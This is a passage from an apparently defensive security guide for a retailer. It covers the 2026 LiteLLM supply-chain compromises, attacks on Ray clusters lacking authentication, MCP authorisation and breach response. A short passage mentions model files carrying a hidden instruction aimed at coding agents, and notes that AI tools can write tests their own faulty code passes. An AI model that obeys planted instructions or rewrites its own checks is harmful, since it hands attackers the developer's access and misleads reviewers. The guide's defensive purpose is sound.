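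Tests offer limited reassurance when the AI tool that wrote the code also wrote them, because a tool that misunderstands the requirement may write faulty code and a test that the faulty code passes. A person should write or approve the tests for logins, access rights and refunds, and the tool should not be able to change them without a separate review. A second AI tool can help search for flaws, as Claude Code did when Wiz's researchers examined LiteLLM, but a person still has to confirm what it finds.

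Review can also become a bottleneck. If five developers each submit four AI-written changes a day and a careful review takes 30 minutes, the team needs ten hours of reviewing a day. The retailer can rely on automated tests for changes such as a new button colour and reserve human review for code that touches personal data, money, credentials or the training job. It should sort changes by the files they affect, because the AI tool's description of a change could be wrong.

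The coding agent belongs in the development environment (8.31), with synthetic data and no production credentials. An agent that followed the hidden instruction from the three GGUF models aimed at coding agents would have run the attacker's script with whatever access the developer had given it.

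## How two LiteLLM releases were compromised in 2026

The retailer can control its own releases, but it also installs software that other people release. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. In March they stole a token for publishing LiteLLM's packages, and in October they took over its release process. Both attacks were supply-chain compromises, which reach victims through software or services they trust. Neither needed the LiteLLM coding flaws discussed under vulnerability management.

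### March: from Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Its maker, Aqua Security, disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days instead of cancelling them all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as explaining that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

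On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a companion tool that runs Trivy in automated builds. Tags are labels that a project's owner can move from one piece of code to another, so builds set to use an old, trusted version received the malicious code instead.

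LiteLLM ran Trivy whenever it built its software. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that the build script always installed the newest version and did not check the file against a known hash. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes: all the build steps shared one environment, and it contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read those credentials.

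One of these credentials was a token for PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the token's exposure to Trivy, although BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* says that nobody has confirmed the exact machine or session. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process.

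The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud accounts, databases, servers and build systems, along with cryptocurrency wallets and command history. It encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an attacker-owned address that resembled LiteLLM's. It then installed a back door and spread to other machines in the same cluster where it could.

Version 1.82.7 ran the malware only when a program used LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran it every time Python started. If the retailer's training environment had contained 1.82.8 because another library required LiteLLM, any Python script there would have run the malware, even a ticket-counting script that didn't use LiteLLM.

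### How long the March packages were available

Published figures for the length of the exposure range from 40 minutes to about five hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the first upload at 10:39 UTC and said the packages were live for about 40 minutes, which would mean until roughly 11:20.

Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. A bug in the malware had made it keep starting copies of itself until his computer crashed. Willison (2026) quotes McMahon's record of the investigation, in which a fresh download from PyPI still contained the malicious file.

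Integrity360 and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* both say that PyPI quarantined the project at about 13:38, which blocked further downloads, so the best estimate is three hours. The longer figures probably count the time until the files were deleted, which Integrity360 puts at 15:27 and Dholakia and Jaff at no later than 16:00. A company checking its own systems should use the widest window, as LiteLLM advised, because an internal copy of PyPI can keep supplying a package after PyPI blocks it.

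### Whom the March attack reached

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at nearly 2,500. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports both figures.

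These counts include every organisation linked to the stolen data, and attackers could have gone on to break into far fewer. One company may own several domains, and a domain may appear because a contractor's laptop held a password for it. An organisation missing from this archive could still have lost data that the attackers stored elsewhere.

One of the companies affected by the attack was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. A data firm holds its clients' material as well as its own, so an attack on it can put clients at risk even if they have never installed LiteLLM or Trivy. The retailer faces the same risk through its labelling contractor.

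A firm can limit what malware finds in a gateway. Many gateways keep every provider key in memory while they run, and any library they load can read those keys. The gateway could instead fetch each key from a separate store when it needs one, using a short-lived credential. Malware inside the gateway could still request keys, but the store would log each request and staff could cut off access in one place.

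### October: the key that nobody revoked

On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and recorded that the exposed keys needed revoking, but nobody revoked the master key.

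On 10 October, 136 days later, an unidentified attacker used it to enter the Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, carried all the owner's rights and worked without a second login factor.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker added build jobs that evening that sent two engineers' GitHub tokens to an outside address, then deleted the jobs' records within minutes. The attacker also took tokens for other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to AI providers.

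LiteLLM discovered the intrusion only after the malicious release on 21 October. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California, where LiteLLM's staff were mostly asleep:

- **10:08 to 11:08:** The attacker tried to make the release process take its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a copy whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
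- **11:40:** LiteLLM's release process published version 1.107.0 on PyPI. Container images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway) followed at 11:46.
- **11:53:** The attacker began deleting the records of the release.
- **12:06:** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack.
- **Shortly before 13:00:** LiteLLM's staff became aware of it.
- **13:23:** PyPI froze the package.
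- **14:20:** LiteLLM removed the last container images, after waking the people who had access to that registry.

A release normally needed the approval of a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

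The package had been on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That count is a poor guide to the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

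Some early reports blamed tokens left in LiteLLM's logs, which was the company's first theory. Jensen and Wang's account replaced that theory two days after the attack.

### Each step and the control for it

Most of the controls in this table applied at LiteLLM, but the first row concerns Aqua and the fifth concerns LiteLLM's users.

| Date | Step in the attack | Control | What would have stopped or revealed it |
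|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 March | Aqua replaces its credentials over several days | 5.17 Authentication information | Cancelling all the old credentials at once |
| After 19 March | LiteLLM's build installs the newest Trivy | 5.21 Technology supply chain | A fixed version, checked against its hash |
| After 19 March | Trivy reads the publishing token | 8.2 Privileged access rights | A separate environment for the scan, with no publishing credentials |
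| 24 March | The attackers upload packages directly to PyPI | 8.16 Monitoring activities | An alert for any package without a matching build |
| 24 March | Users install the new versions | 5.21; 8.32 Change management | A fixed version, and a few days' wait before updating |
| 27 May | An employee publishes the master key | 8.12 Data leakage prevention | A check that blocks commits containing keys |
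| 27 May to 10 October | The key keeps working | 5.17 | Revoking the key and testing that it fails |
| 10 October | The Agent Platform gives up the owner's token | 5.16 Identity management; 8.2 | A service account that can only propose changes |
| 10 October | Build jobs send out two more tokens | 8.15 Logging; 8.16 | A copy of the records elsewhere, and an alert when someone deletes the originals |
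| 21 October | The owner's token switches off a restriction | 8.16 | An alert to the other owner, and a pause before the next release |
| 21 October | Two stolen identities start and approve the release | 5.3 Segregation of duties | An approval that needs a physical device |
| 21 October | The release uses code from the lookalike repository | 8.29 Security testing | A check of the source's exact name before publication |

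No single measure in the table would have made LiteLLM safe. For instance, running Trivy in a separate environment would have protected the publishing token, but malicious code in the scanner could still have read the source code it was scanning. The easiest measure that was missed was revoking the master key, which would have taken one person a few minutes in May.

### A security scanner is a supplier with privileges

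A scanner is a program from an outside supplier, and it often runs automatically on every build, in an environment that holds valuable credentials. Teams tend to treat scanners as part of their defences and review them less strictly than other software. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it did not need a token that could publish packages.

The retailer should therefore run its scanner under a separate service account, with read access to the files it checks and no other credentials. The scanner needs internet access only to fetch its list of vulnerabilities. If a malicious version of the scanner arrives anyway, it can steal little and has few places to send the stolen data.

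Pinning a dependency to a fixed version reduces the chance of installing a malicious one. A version number or tag is not always enough, because attackers can redirect it to different code, as they did with the 76 tags. If the build also checks the file's hash, it fails when the contents have changed. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's own container image because the image pinned its dependencies, but the script that installed Trivy did not pin Trivy's version.

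Pinning appears to have protected many users in October too. Help Net Security reports an estimate of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. At that rate, people and build systems would download it about 235,000 times in an hour and 43 minutes:

23,000,000 ÷ 7 ÷ 24 ÷ 60 × 103 ≈ 235,000

Wiz counted 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, about 21% of that number. The percentage is a rough estimate because downloads vary over the day, but it suggests that most downloads were of older versions.

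Pinning stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so someone has to choose each update. A waiting period helps. If the retailer had waited three days before installing new versions of LiteLLM, it would have avoided all three malicious releases, because each disappeared within hours. It could shorten the wait for an urgent fix after comparing the package with the public source code. That comparison would have revealed the malware in October, because the official source code for 1.107.0 did not contain it, according to *Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode* (2026) in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. Waiting relies on other people to install the new version first and notice the problem, as McMahon did when his computer crashed.

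### Removing a leaked key from view does not revoke it

LiteLLM's staff overwrote the commit in May, which changed what visitors saw in the repository, but the key still opened the Agent Platform for anyone who had copied it. GitHub may also still show an overwritten commit to anyone who has its identifier. Jensen and Wang's October report links to the original file.

Staff had correctly identified that the key needed to be revoked, but they failed to follow up. The retailer can prevent this by treating a leaked key as an incident that stays open until someone has tried the old key and seen the system refuse it. Staff should then search the logs for any use of the key since the leak. Replacing a key that opens many systems may require switching off a service for an hour, which is one reason people postpone it.

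The order in which credentials are replaced matters when an attacker may already be inside. Suppose the retailer replaces two of its ten credentials each day. On the first day, the attacker can still use the other eight, and if one of those can read the store where staff put the new credentials, the attacker gets the new ones too. Aqua described this problem in March. In October, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, then restored access from that account. This temporarily stopped most work, but it left the attacker without a working account to collect the new tokens.

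### Two approvals from one intruder

Requiring two people protects a release only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing a given engineer's token. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting two particular engineers' tokens is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. If one break-in yields both tokens, the chance is close to 2%. At LiteLLM, the attacker obtained both engineers' tokens through the same build system within about a minute.

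The office device would have been harder to steal over the internet, but the relaxed rule was probably not decisive. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule without help. They believe the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the audit logs.

An approval rule is therefore only as secure as the accounts that can change it. The retailer's release approver should confirm each release with a physical security key, so that a token copied from a server cannot approve anything. Nobody should do daily work from the account that can change the rule, and no program should hold its token. A change to the rule should also alert someone outside the release team and block releases for a set time. The attacker switched off LiteLLM's restriction in the middle of the night in California, so a one-hour block would have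 been too short, but a twelve-hour block would have lasted until the working day.

The retailer will sometimes need to relax a rule, as LiteLLM did to publish more bug fixes. Under control 8.32, the retailer can handle this like any other change, with a named approver, an end date and a substitute safeguard. For example, it could allow any two engineers to approve releases for a week if both use security keys.

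### What LiteLLM changed after March, and what held

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the affected keys and deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code. On 30 March, it announced its ISO 27001 recertification and published version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt release process. Some of its changes worked better than others in October.

LiteLLM moved to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts packages from a named build process and gives that process a temporary credential. LiteLLM therefore no longer needed a stored token like the one the attackers had stolen in March. The October attacker had to take over the release process instead, which took more steps and left more traces.

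Approval rules on the restricted release repository initially blocked the attacker's malicious change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

The release process signed the malicious images, so their signatures were valid. LiteLLM had also made its image tags unchangeable, but general tags such as "latest" follow new releases, so they still led to the malicious version. The build record named the lookalike repository as the source, so anyone who had compared that name with the expected one could have detected the attack and rejected the image.

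LiteLLM had planned to run scans, tests and publishing in isolated environments with fewer credentials. In October, the attacker's build jobs could still collect two engineers' tokens and several tokens for internal systems, so the company had either not finished this work or not applied it everywhere.

**Pinned dependencies.** The October attack did not come through a dependency, so it did not test this change.

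The October attack did not affect LiteLLM's paying customers who used its private registry. Since November, the company has signed its images without a stored key, according to LiteLLM's updates. Attackers therefore have no signing key to steal, but this change would not have stopped the October attack.

### Supplier controls at the retailer

Many organisations carry out the supplier controls (5.19 to 5.23) by sending each supplier a questionnaire, which would have revealed little here. A customer who asked LiteLLM in September whether releases needed a separate approval would have been told that they did, but this stopped being true in October.

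Under 5.19, the retailer should rank its suppliers by what their software can access. Trivy and LiteLLM would then rank near the top, even though both are available free of charge and would rank near the bottom by annual cost.

The commercial model provider and the labelling contractor can promise by contract (5.20) to report a breach within a day and to list their own important suppliers. Users of free software usually have no such contract, so most of their protection has to come from 5.21, through pinned versions, hashes and a waiting period. The retailer can also keep approved packages in a private store and have every build install from there.

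Monitoring suppliers (control 5.22) includes following their security notices, and someone has to be on duty to read them. Control 5.23 covers the cloud services the retailer uses to build its software. The retailer should know who owns its GitHub organisation and which programs have tokens for it, and should remove tokens left over from experiments.

The retailer should also keep a list of every credential that its gateway can reach, with instructions for replacing each one. In October, a company that learned of the attack when PyPI froze the package had less than three hours before the attacker began testing stolen cloud logins. Without a list, staff would have spent much of that time working out which keys the gateway held.

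## Adding authentication and logging after release

The attackers who took over LiteLLM's release process had to get past its approval rules first. Some AI software has come out with no such checks, and its developers have added them later, as Moltbook did in a hurry one January night. The usual advice is to build authentication and logging in from the start, because controls added after release tend to fail. The argument has five premises:

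- Nobody can reconstruct what happened before logging began.
- Copies that people have already installed keep their old defaults.
- Mandatory authentication breaks existing users' programs, so developers introduce it as an option.
- Nobody can recall data and keys that an attacker has already copied.
- Fixes cost more the later they come.

Ray is software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its developers released a built-in login more than two years after researchers reported that it was missing, and attackers exploited the gap in the meantime.

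### How Ray did without a login

Ray coordinates a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs, which can be any command, through a web dashboard, and Ray runs them on the cluster. On 28 August 2023, the security firm Bishop Fox (2023) told Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, that the software would run jobs from anyone who could reach the dashboard. In a demonstration, a single web request made Ray print a machine's list of user accounts. Ray had an optional mode that checked certificates, but it was off by default and could not give users different permissions.

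Ray's missing login was assigned the identifier CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale fixed four other flaws reported around that time but argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that this one was not a vulnerability or even a bug. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so the company placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told users to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. It also feared that users would trust a login too much and neglect network security, but it promised to add one in a future release.

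In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers were using exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The compromised machines also held database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. Anyscale responded with a program that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet (*Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, 2024), but did not yet add a login.

A second campaign became public on 18 November 2025. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe in *ShadowRay 2.0* how the attackers used Ray's scheduling to run malware on every machine in a cluster, then used those machines to look for more victims. The malware used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

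Three days later, Anyscale announced token authentication, which makes a cluster reject any request without a shared secret. Ray 2.52.0 added the feature, but users had to turn it on themselves. Anyscale dates the release to 26 November, while piwheels' Python package listing, *ray*, gives 21 November.

### How many servers attackers reached

Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. That figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and is a count of servers that answered, not of victims. The researchers confirmed only "a portion" of them as vulnerable or compromised, without saying how many, and noted that some were decoys set up to attract attackers.

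The size of the increase is also uncertain. The article compares the 230,000 with a few thousand servers in the earlier research, but one of its captions gives the increase as tenfold, which would imply a starting point above 20,000.

The 2024 figures are also uncertain. Oligo Security reported thousands of compromised servers, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide. Both could be right if only one machine in each cluster was visible from outside, since Oligo Security also reported hundreds of compromised clusters with many machines each.

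### An attack from inside the controlled network

Anyscale's position depended on companies being able to keep attackers out of the network where Ray runs. CVE-2025-62593, another flaw that Ray 2.52.0 fixed, shows how hard that is. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops, even if their dashboard was not open to the internet.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how an attacker's web page could submit a job to Ray on a developer's own machine. To block requests from web pages, Ray refused any whose browser identification began with "Mozilla", but Firefox and Safari let a page change that identification. The attacker also had to get around the browser's rule that a page may freely exchange data only with its own site. The attacker did this by pointing the site's name first at a server on the internet and then at the developer's machine, so the browser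 treated both as the same site. The developer only had to open a malicious page or receive a malicious advertisement.

The developer's browser carried out the attacker's request from inside the trusted network, so a firewall around the office would not have prevented the attack. Requiring a token would have prevented it, because the attacker could not guess the token or read it from the page.

CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A fix had been available for almost nine months. Saglam, who works for Anyscale, now describes isolation and authentication as complementary. That position is reasonable, and quite different from the company's 2023 view that the missing login was not a bug.

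### What other records can replace a log

If the retailer starts logging access to its training cluster on 1 November, it can't tell a customer who read her ticket in September, because that access was never recorded. The entries missing from Copilot's audit log can't be recovered for the same reason.

Other records can partly make up for missing logs. Ray's dashboard keeps a history of jobs, which Oligo Security's researchers read on compromised clusters. The oldest attack they found dated from 5 September 2023, 12 weeks before the CVE appeared. The attacker had opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The researchers also used a public leaderboard to find out how much cryptocurrency mining one attacker's machines had done.

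These substitutes have large gaps. The job history contains the command that opened the shell, but not necessarily what the attacker typed into it afterwards, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one shell that stayed open for 22 hours. The history also doesn't identify anyone, because nobody had logged in. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could delete jobs, so an empty history is weak evidence that nothing happened. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that versions up to 2.53.0 still accepted some delete requests without authentication by default.

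So the premise holds for the question investigators most want to answer, who read what, but it is too strong when applied to whether an attack took place.

Logging without authentication achieves little, since the log can record a network address but no user. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a single token for the whole cluster, so a log could show that the requester had the token, but not which engineer it was. The retailer would need individual logins in front of the cluster to identify the engineer.

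### Old copies and old defaults

Ray's default has changed in stages. The table is based on Ray's documentation from November 2026 and its documentation for the version still in development.

| Version | Cluster that a script starts on its own machine | Cluster that an administrator starts by command |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No tokens | No tokens |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off unless the user switches tokens on | Off unless the user switches tokens on |
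| 2.59 and 2.60 | On, with an automatic token | On if the machine already has a token; otherwise Ray logs a warning and starts without one |
| 2.61 | On, with an automatic token | On; Ray refuses to start without a token |

Version 2.59 came out on 2 October 2026. The newest release on PyPI on 29 November was 2.60.1, so users did not yet have the strictest default. In December 2026, an administrator who installs Ray and starts a cluster in the usual way may still see only a warning and get a cluster with no authentication.

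New defaults also reach only people who update. pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics from autumn 2026, lists the most popular versions over the previous three months. Four versions from April 2026 or earlier (2.53.0, 2.54.0, 2.55.0 and 2.55.1) accounted for 24 million downloads, about a quarter of the total. The figures include automated builds, which may download the same old version thousands of times, so they don't show how many clusters are out of date. They also exclude copies that were installed before those three months and never updated.

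Pinned dependencies make this worse, because a build that always installs Ray 2.50 will never receive the new default.

As with LiteLLM's example key, a vulnerability scan can report no problems while the service is open to everyone. On 26 November 2025, the security company VulnCheck issued CVE-2025-34351 because Ray's token authentication was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, shows that the CVE had been rejected by 2 December. The stated reasons were that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that it conflicted with the 2023 CVE. The 2023 CVE was still marked as disputed in August 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), and Oligo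 Security found that many scanners ignore disputed entries.

The rejection is defensible as record-keeping, since two CVEs for one missing control would confuse people. But it is based on the vendor's assumptions about where Ray runs, and the retailer has to assess where its own copy runs.

The provider of a hosted service can change its security controls without asking customers to install anything. Microsoft could correct Copilot's logging this way, on its own servers. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray already had authentication when the attacks of 2024 came to light. A company that supplies Ray as part of a larger product can also change Ray's default for its customers. Red Hat did this in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, which enforces network isolation and authentication around Ray clusters.

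### Why authentication arrives as an option

The history of Ray's authentication token largely confirms the third premise. Oligo Security reported in 2024 that Anyscale had put off adding authorisation because the work was complex and might break existing programs. When Ray added the token in 2025, Saglam wrote that it would be off by default at first "to ease migration". He called it an "opt-out" in his announcement, but users had to opt in.

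The fear of breakage was justified, because from version 2.61 every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token. A machine with the wrong token, or none, cannot join. The software that collects performance measurements also needs the token unless an administrator exempts it. A cluster cannot accept some clients with a token and others without, so a team with 40 scheduled jobs has to prepare all 40 before it switches.

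Anyscale then began to require token authentication, starting with the simplest case, in which one script starts Ray on one machine. There, Ray can create the token and store it where the script will find it, so most users don't have to do anything. For larger clusters, Anyscale added a warning first, and a later version will refuse to start without a token. Reaching this point took about a year from the first release with tokens. A faster schedule was probably possible, though nobody outside the company can say how many users it would have cut off.

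### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

MCP, the protocol that connects models to outside tools, went through something similar in less time. Anthropic published it in November 2024 without a standard way for a server to check who was calling. Many early servers were small programs on the user's computer, where a separate login would have added little security. People soon began running servers that others could reach over the internet.

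The March 2025 revision of the MCP specification added authorisation based on OAuth. Developers objected that it made each MCP server issue and manage credentials, a job that most companies already give to a separate login system. The June 2025 revision separated the server's role from the login system's. It also required clients to name the server each token was for, so that a malicious server could not reuse the token elsewhere. Authorisation remained optional for implementers, including in the November 2025 revision.

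Surveys from the months after these changes found many servers without authentication. In July 2025, the security company Knostic identified 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools to a caller who had not logged in. That month, Trend Micro reported 492 exposed servers with neither client authentication nor encryption. In October, Astrix Security examined the code of about 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on long-lived keys for the services behind them, while 8.5% used OAuth.

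These numbers measure different things. A server that lists its tools may still refuse to run them, and some servers, such as those that search a product's documentation, are public on purpose. Astrix looked at published code, much of which may never have run on a public address. Still, none of the three surveys suggests that a new chapter in the specification quickly changed what people ran.

In May 2026, the security company Intruder reported on a larger scan, covering about a million exposed services. Intruder sells scanning, so it benefits when readers decide they need a scan. Like Shodan's 230,000, its figure counts services that anyone on the internet can reach, whether or not they require authentication.

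### Stolen keys, stolen data and intruders who stay

The fourth premise applies equally to keys and data, but a copied key becomes useless once its owner revokes it. LiteLLM failed to revoke its master key.

One server in the 2025 Ray campaign had access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets. If an attacker copied them, controls added later can't undo the theft. Stolen data can't be changed the way a password can. Customers can't change their past complaints, and a company can replace stolen model weights only by training a new model, which doesn't stop the thief from using the old one.

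An attacker may also still have access after authentication is added. In the 2025 campaign, the malware installed a task that downloaded and ran the attackers' latest script every 15 minutes. The attackers also added their own login key to the machine's administrator account. If the owner had then turned on Ray's token authentication, it would have kept out new intruders but not these attackers. Ray's token doesn't expire, and by default Ray stores it as plain text in a file that anyone with administrator rights on the machine can read.

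The fourth premise is therefore right about data but wrong about keys if someone acts. It is also incomplete, because it leaves out an intruder who is still in the system when authentication is added.

### Whether late fixes cost more

According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), the idea that a defect costs more to fix the later it is found goes back to a 1976 argument by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Many people have repeated the claim since, often with a steeply rising cost curve.

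Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that issues generally became harder to resolve with delay. Fixing them in later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing them soon after the mistake. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on a programmers' blog, reports a general upward trend in a set of fix times but calls the claims of outsized costs discredited folklore.

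This is good evidence against a general law. It is weaker evidence about a missing login, because the study measured the effort of resolving issues, and much of the cost of a late login falls on other people. Suppose the retailer has an internal service without authentication. Adding a login takes an engineer two days, and changing each program that calls the service takes half a day:

- before release, with one calling program: 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 days
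- two years later, with 15 calling programs: 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 days
- two years later, still with one calling program: 2.5 days

Adding authentication after release takes more work as the number of callers grows, and a system's age matters only because it gains callers over time. This fits the finding of Menzies and colleagues, since most defects are in code that no outsider has built on. Ray's callers belong to thousands of organisations, and each has to distribute its own tokens. Nobody has published how long Anyscale's engineers took to write the token code, so it is unclear whether it would have taken less time in 2023.

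The estimate also leaves out incidents. If attackers used the service in those two years, the investigation could easily take more than nine and a half days of an engineer's time.

### The case for releasing early

If late changes often cost no more than early ones, there is a reasonable argument for waiting. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Kent Beck, a pioneer of agile software development. Beck reasoned that if the cost of change rises slowly, developers should make decisions as late as possible, when they know more, and build only what they need.

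This applies to security controls too. The first version of MCP's authorisation worked badly with companies' login systems, and its designers corrected it within three months because people were trying to use it. If they had delayed the protocol until authorisation was ready, they might have committed to the wrong design. Logging has the same difficulty, according to the draft standard on AI logging.

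Anyscale's concern that authentication could give users a false sense of security also has some merit. Ray sends its token unencrypted unless the user adds encryption, and anyone who has the token can run anything on the cluster. A team that exposed its dashboard to the internet with only the token to protect it would be taking a serious risk.

However, Beck's argument applies to things developers can fix later without loss, such as a clumsy login page or a log with too few fields. A later release can't recover events that were never logged or undo the exposure of data in an open database. The retailer can get most of the benefit of an early release by first giving the chat to ten employees, with invented orders, no refund account and a simple password. It would learn what to log, and an intruder would find nothing worth taking. Authentication and logging have to be working by the time the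 chat uses real customers' records.

### Microsoft's redesign of Recall

Controls added late worked better in Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent pictures of the screen so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to ship it on new computers on 18 June. Researchers who tried early copies found that the searchable text was in an ordinary database, which malware running under the user's account could read.

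On 7 June, Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and opening it would require the user's face, fingerprint or PIN. A week later it postponed the broad release. The redesigned version encrypts the pictures, ties the keys to the computer's security chip and processes the data in a protected part of memory. Testers received it in November 2024, and general release began in April 2025, about ten months after the original date.

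Most of the five premises did not apply to Recall, because few people had installed the old version, no business depended on it, and hardly anyone had a stored history that could be stolen. Microsoft could make authentication mandatory because there were almost no existing users to disrupt. It added the controls late in the design but before the public release, so Recall is better evidence for delaying a release than for fixing a product afterwards.

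In December 2024, after the redesign, the website Tom's Hardware found that a filter meant to keep card numbers out of the pictures still missed some. A login protects pictures that show card numbers from other people, but it is safer if the software never takes them.

### An order of work for a team that has already released

Suppose the retailer discovers that its fine-tuning cluster has run Ray 2.50 for eight months with the dashboard open to the internet. The staff's first instinct may be to update Ray and switch on the token. That would leave any intruder in place and might destroy evidence. A safer order is:

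1. **Cut the cluster off in both directions.** Staff do this at the cloud company's firewall, outside the machines, so nothing on the disks changes. Blocking incoming traffic stops new jobs. Blocking outgoing traffic cuts off reverse shells, which connect from the inside out.

2. **Copy the evidence.** This includes the job history, the disks and, if possible, the contents of memory, because Oligo Security found miners that never wrote themselves to disk. The cloud company's traffic records and bills may show unexplained activity at night. Staff should do this before anyone restarts a machine.

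3. **Cancel every key the cluster could read.** Staff test that each old key fails, and issue no replacements until the new cluster is ready. The logs of the ticket store and the registry may show whether anyone used the old keys from an unfamiliar address.

4. **Decide whom to tell.** The tickets contain personal data. Under EU law, the retailer generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Without a log, it can't show that nobody read the tickets, so it should not treat the lack of evidence as good news.

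5. **Build a new cluster from clean software.** Cleaning the old one depends on finding every hidden task and added login key. Staff should also compare the stored weights and datasets with hashes recorded elsewhere. If there are none for a model trained in those eight months, retraining it may be the only way to be confident in it.

6. **Start authentication and logging together, before the first job runs.** The new cluster uses Ray's token. A proxy in front of it, which both Bishop Fox and Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend for a dashboard that people need to reach from elsewhere, gives each engineer a separate login (8.5). The proxy sends its log to a store that the cluster cannot change (8.15). New keys carry only the rights that each job needs.

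7. **Move the calling programs one at a time.** The team lists every script and scheduled job that used the old cluster, gives each an owner and tests it on the new one. If the evidence shows no intrusion, the old cluster can keep running behind the firewall for a few weeks, with a fixed closing date. If it shows one, or if nobody can tell, training has to wait.

8. **Look for other copies.** Saglam advises checking pinned versions, the base images from which teams build their software, the machines that run automated builds, and long-lived notebooks. Developers' laptops belong on the list too, because CVE-2025-62593 was a way into those.

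9. **Test the control from outside.** The retailer's weekly login test can cover the cluster too, by submitting harmless jobs with no token and with a false one. The refusals should also appear in the log. If the jobs fail but the log stays empty, the retailer has authentication and still no record of who tried to get past it.

The first three steps can be done in one day if someone has the authority to stop a training run. The retailer should decide in advance who has that authority, because the cluster may be four days into a five-day job when the decision has to be made.

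## What an ISO 27001 certificate shows and what it leaves out

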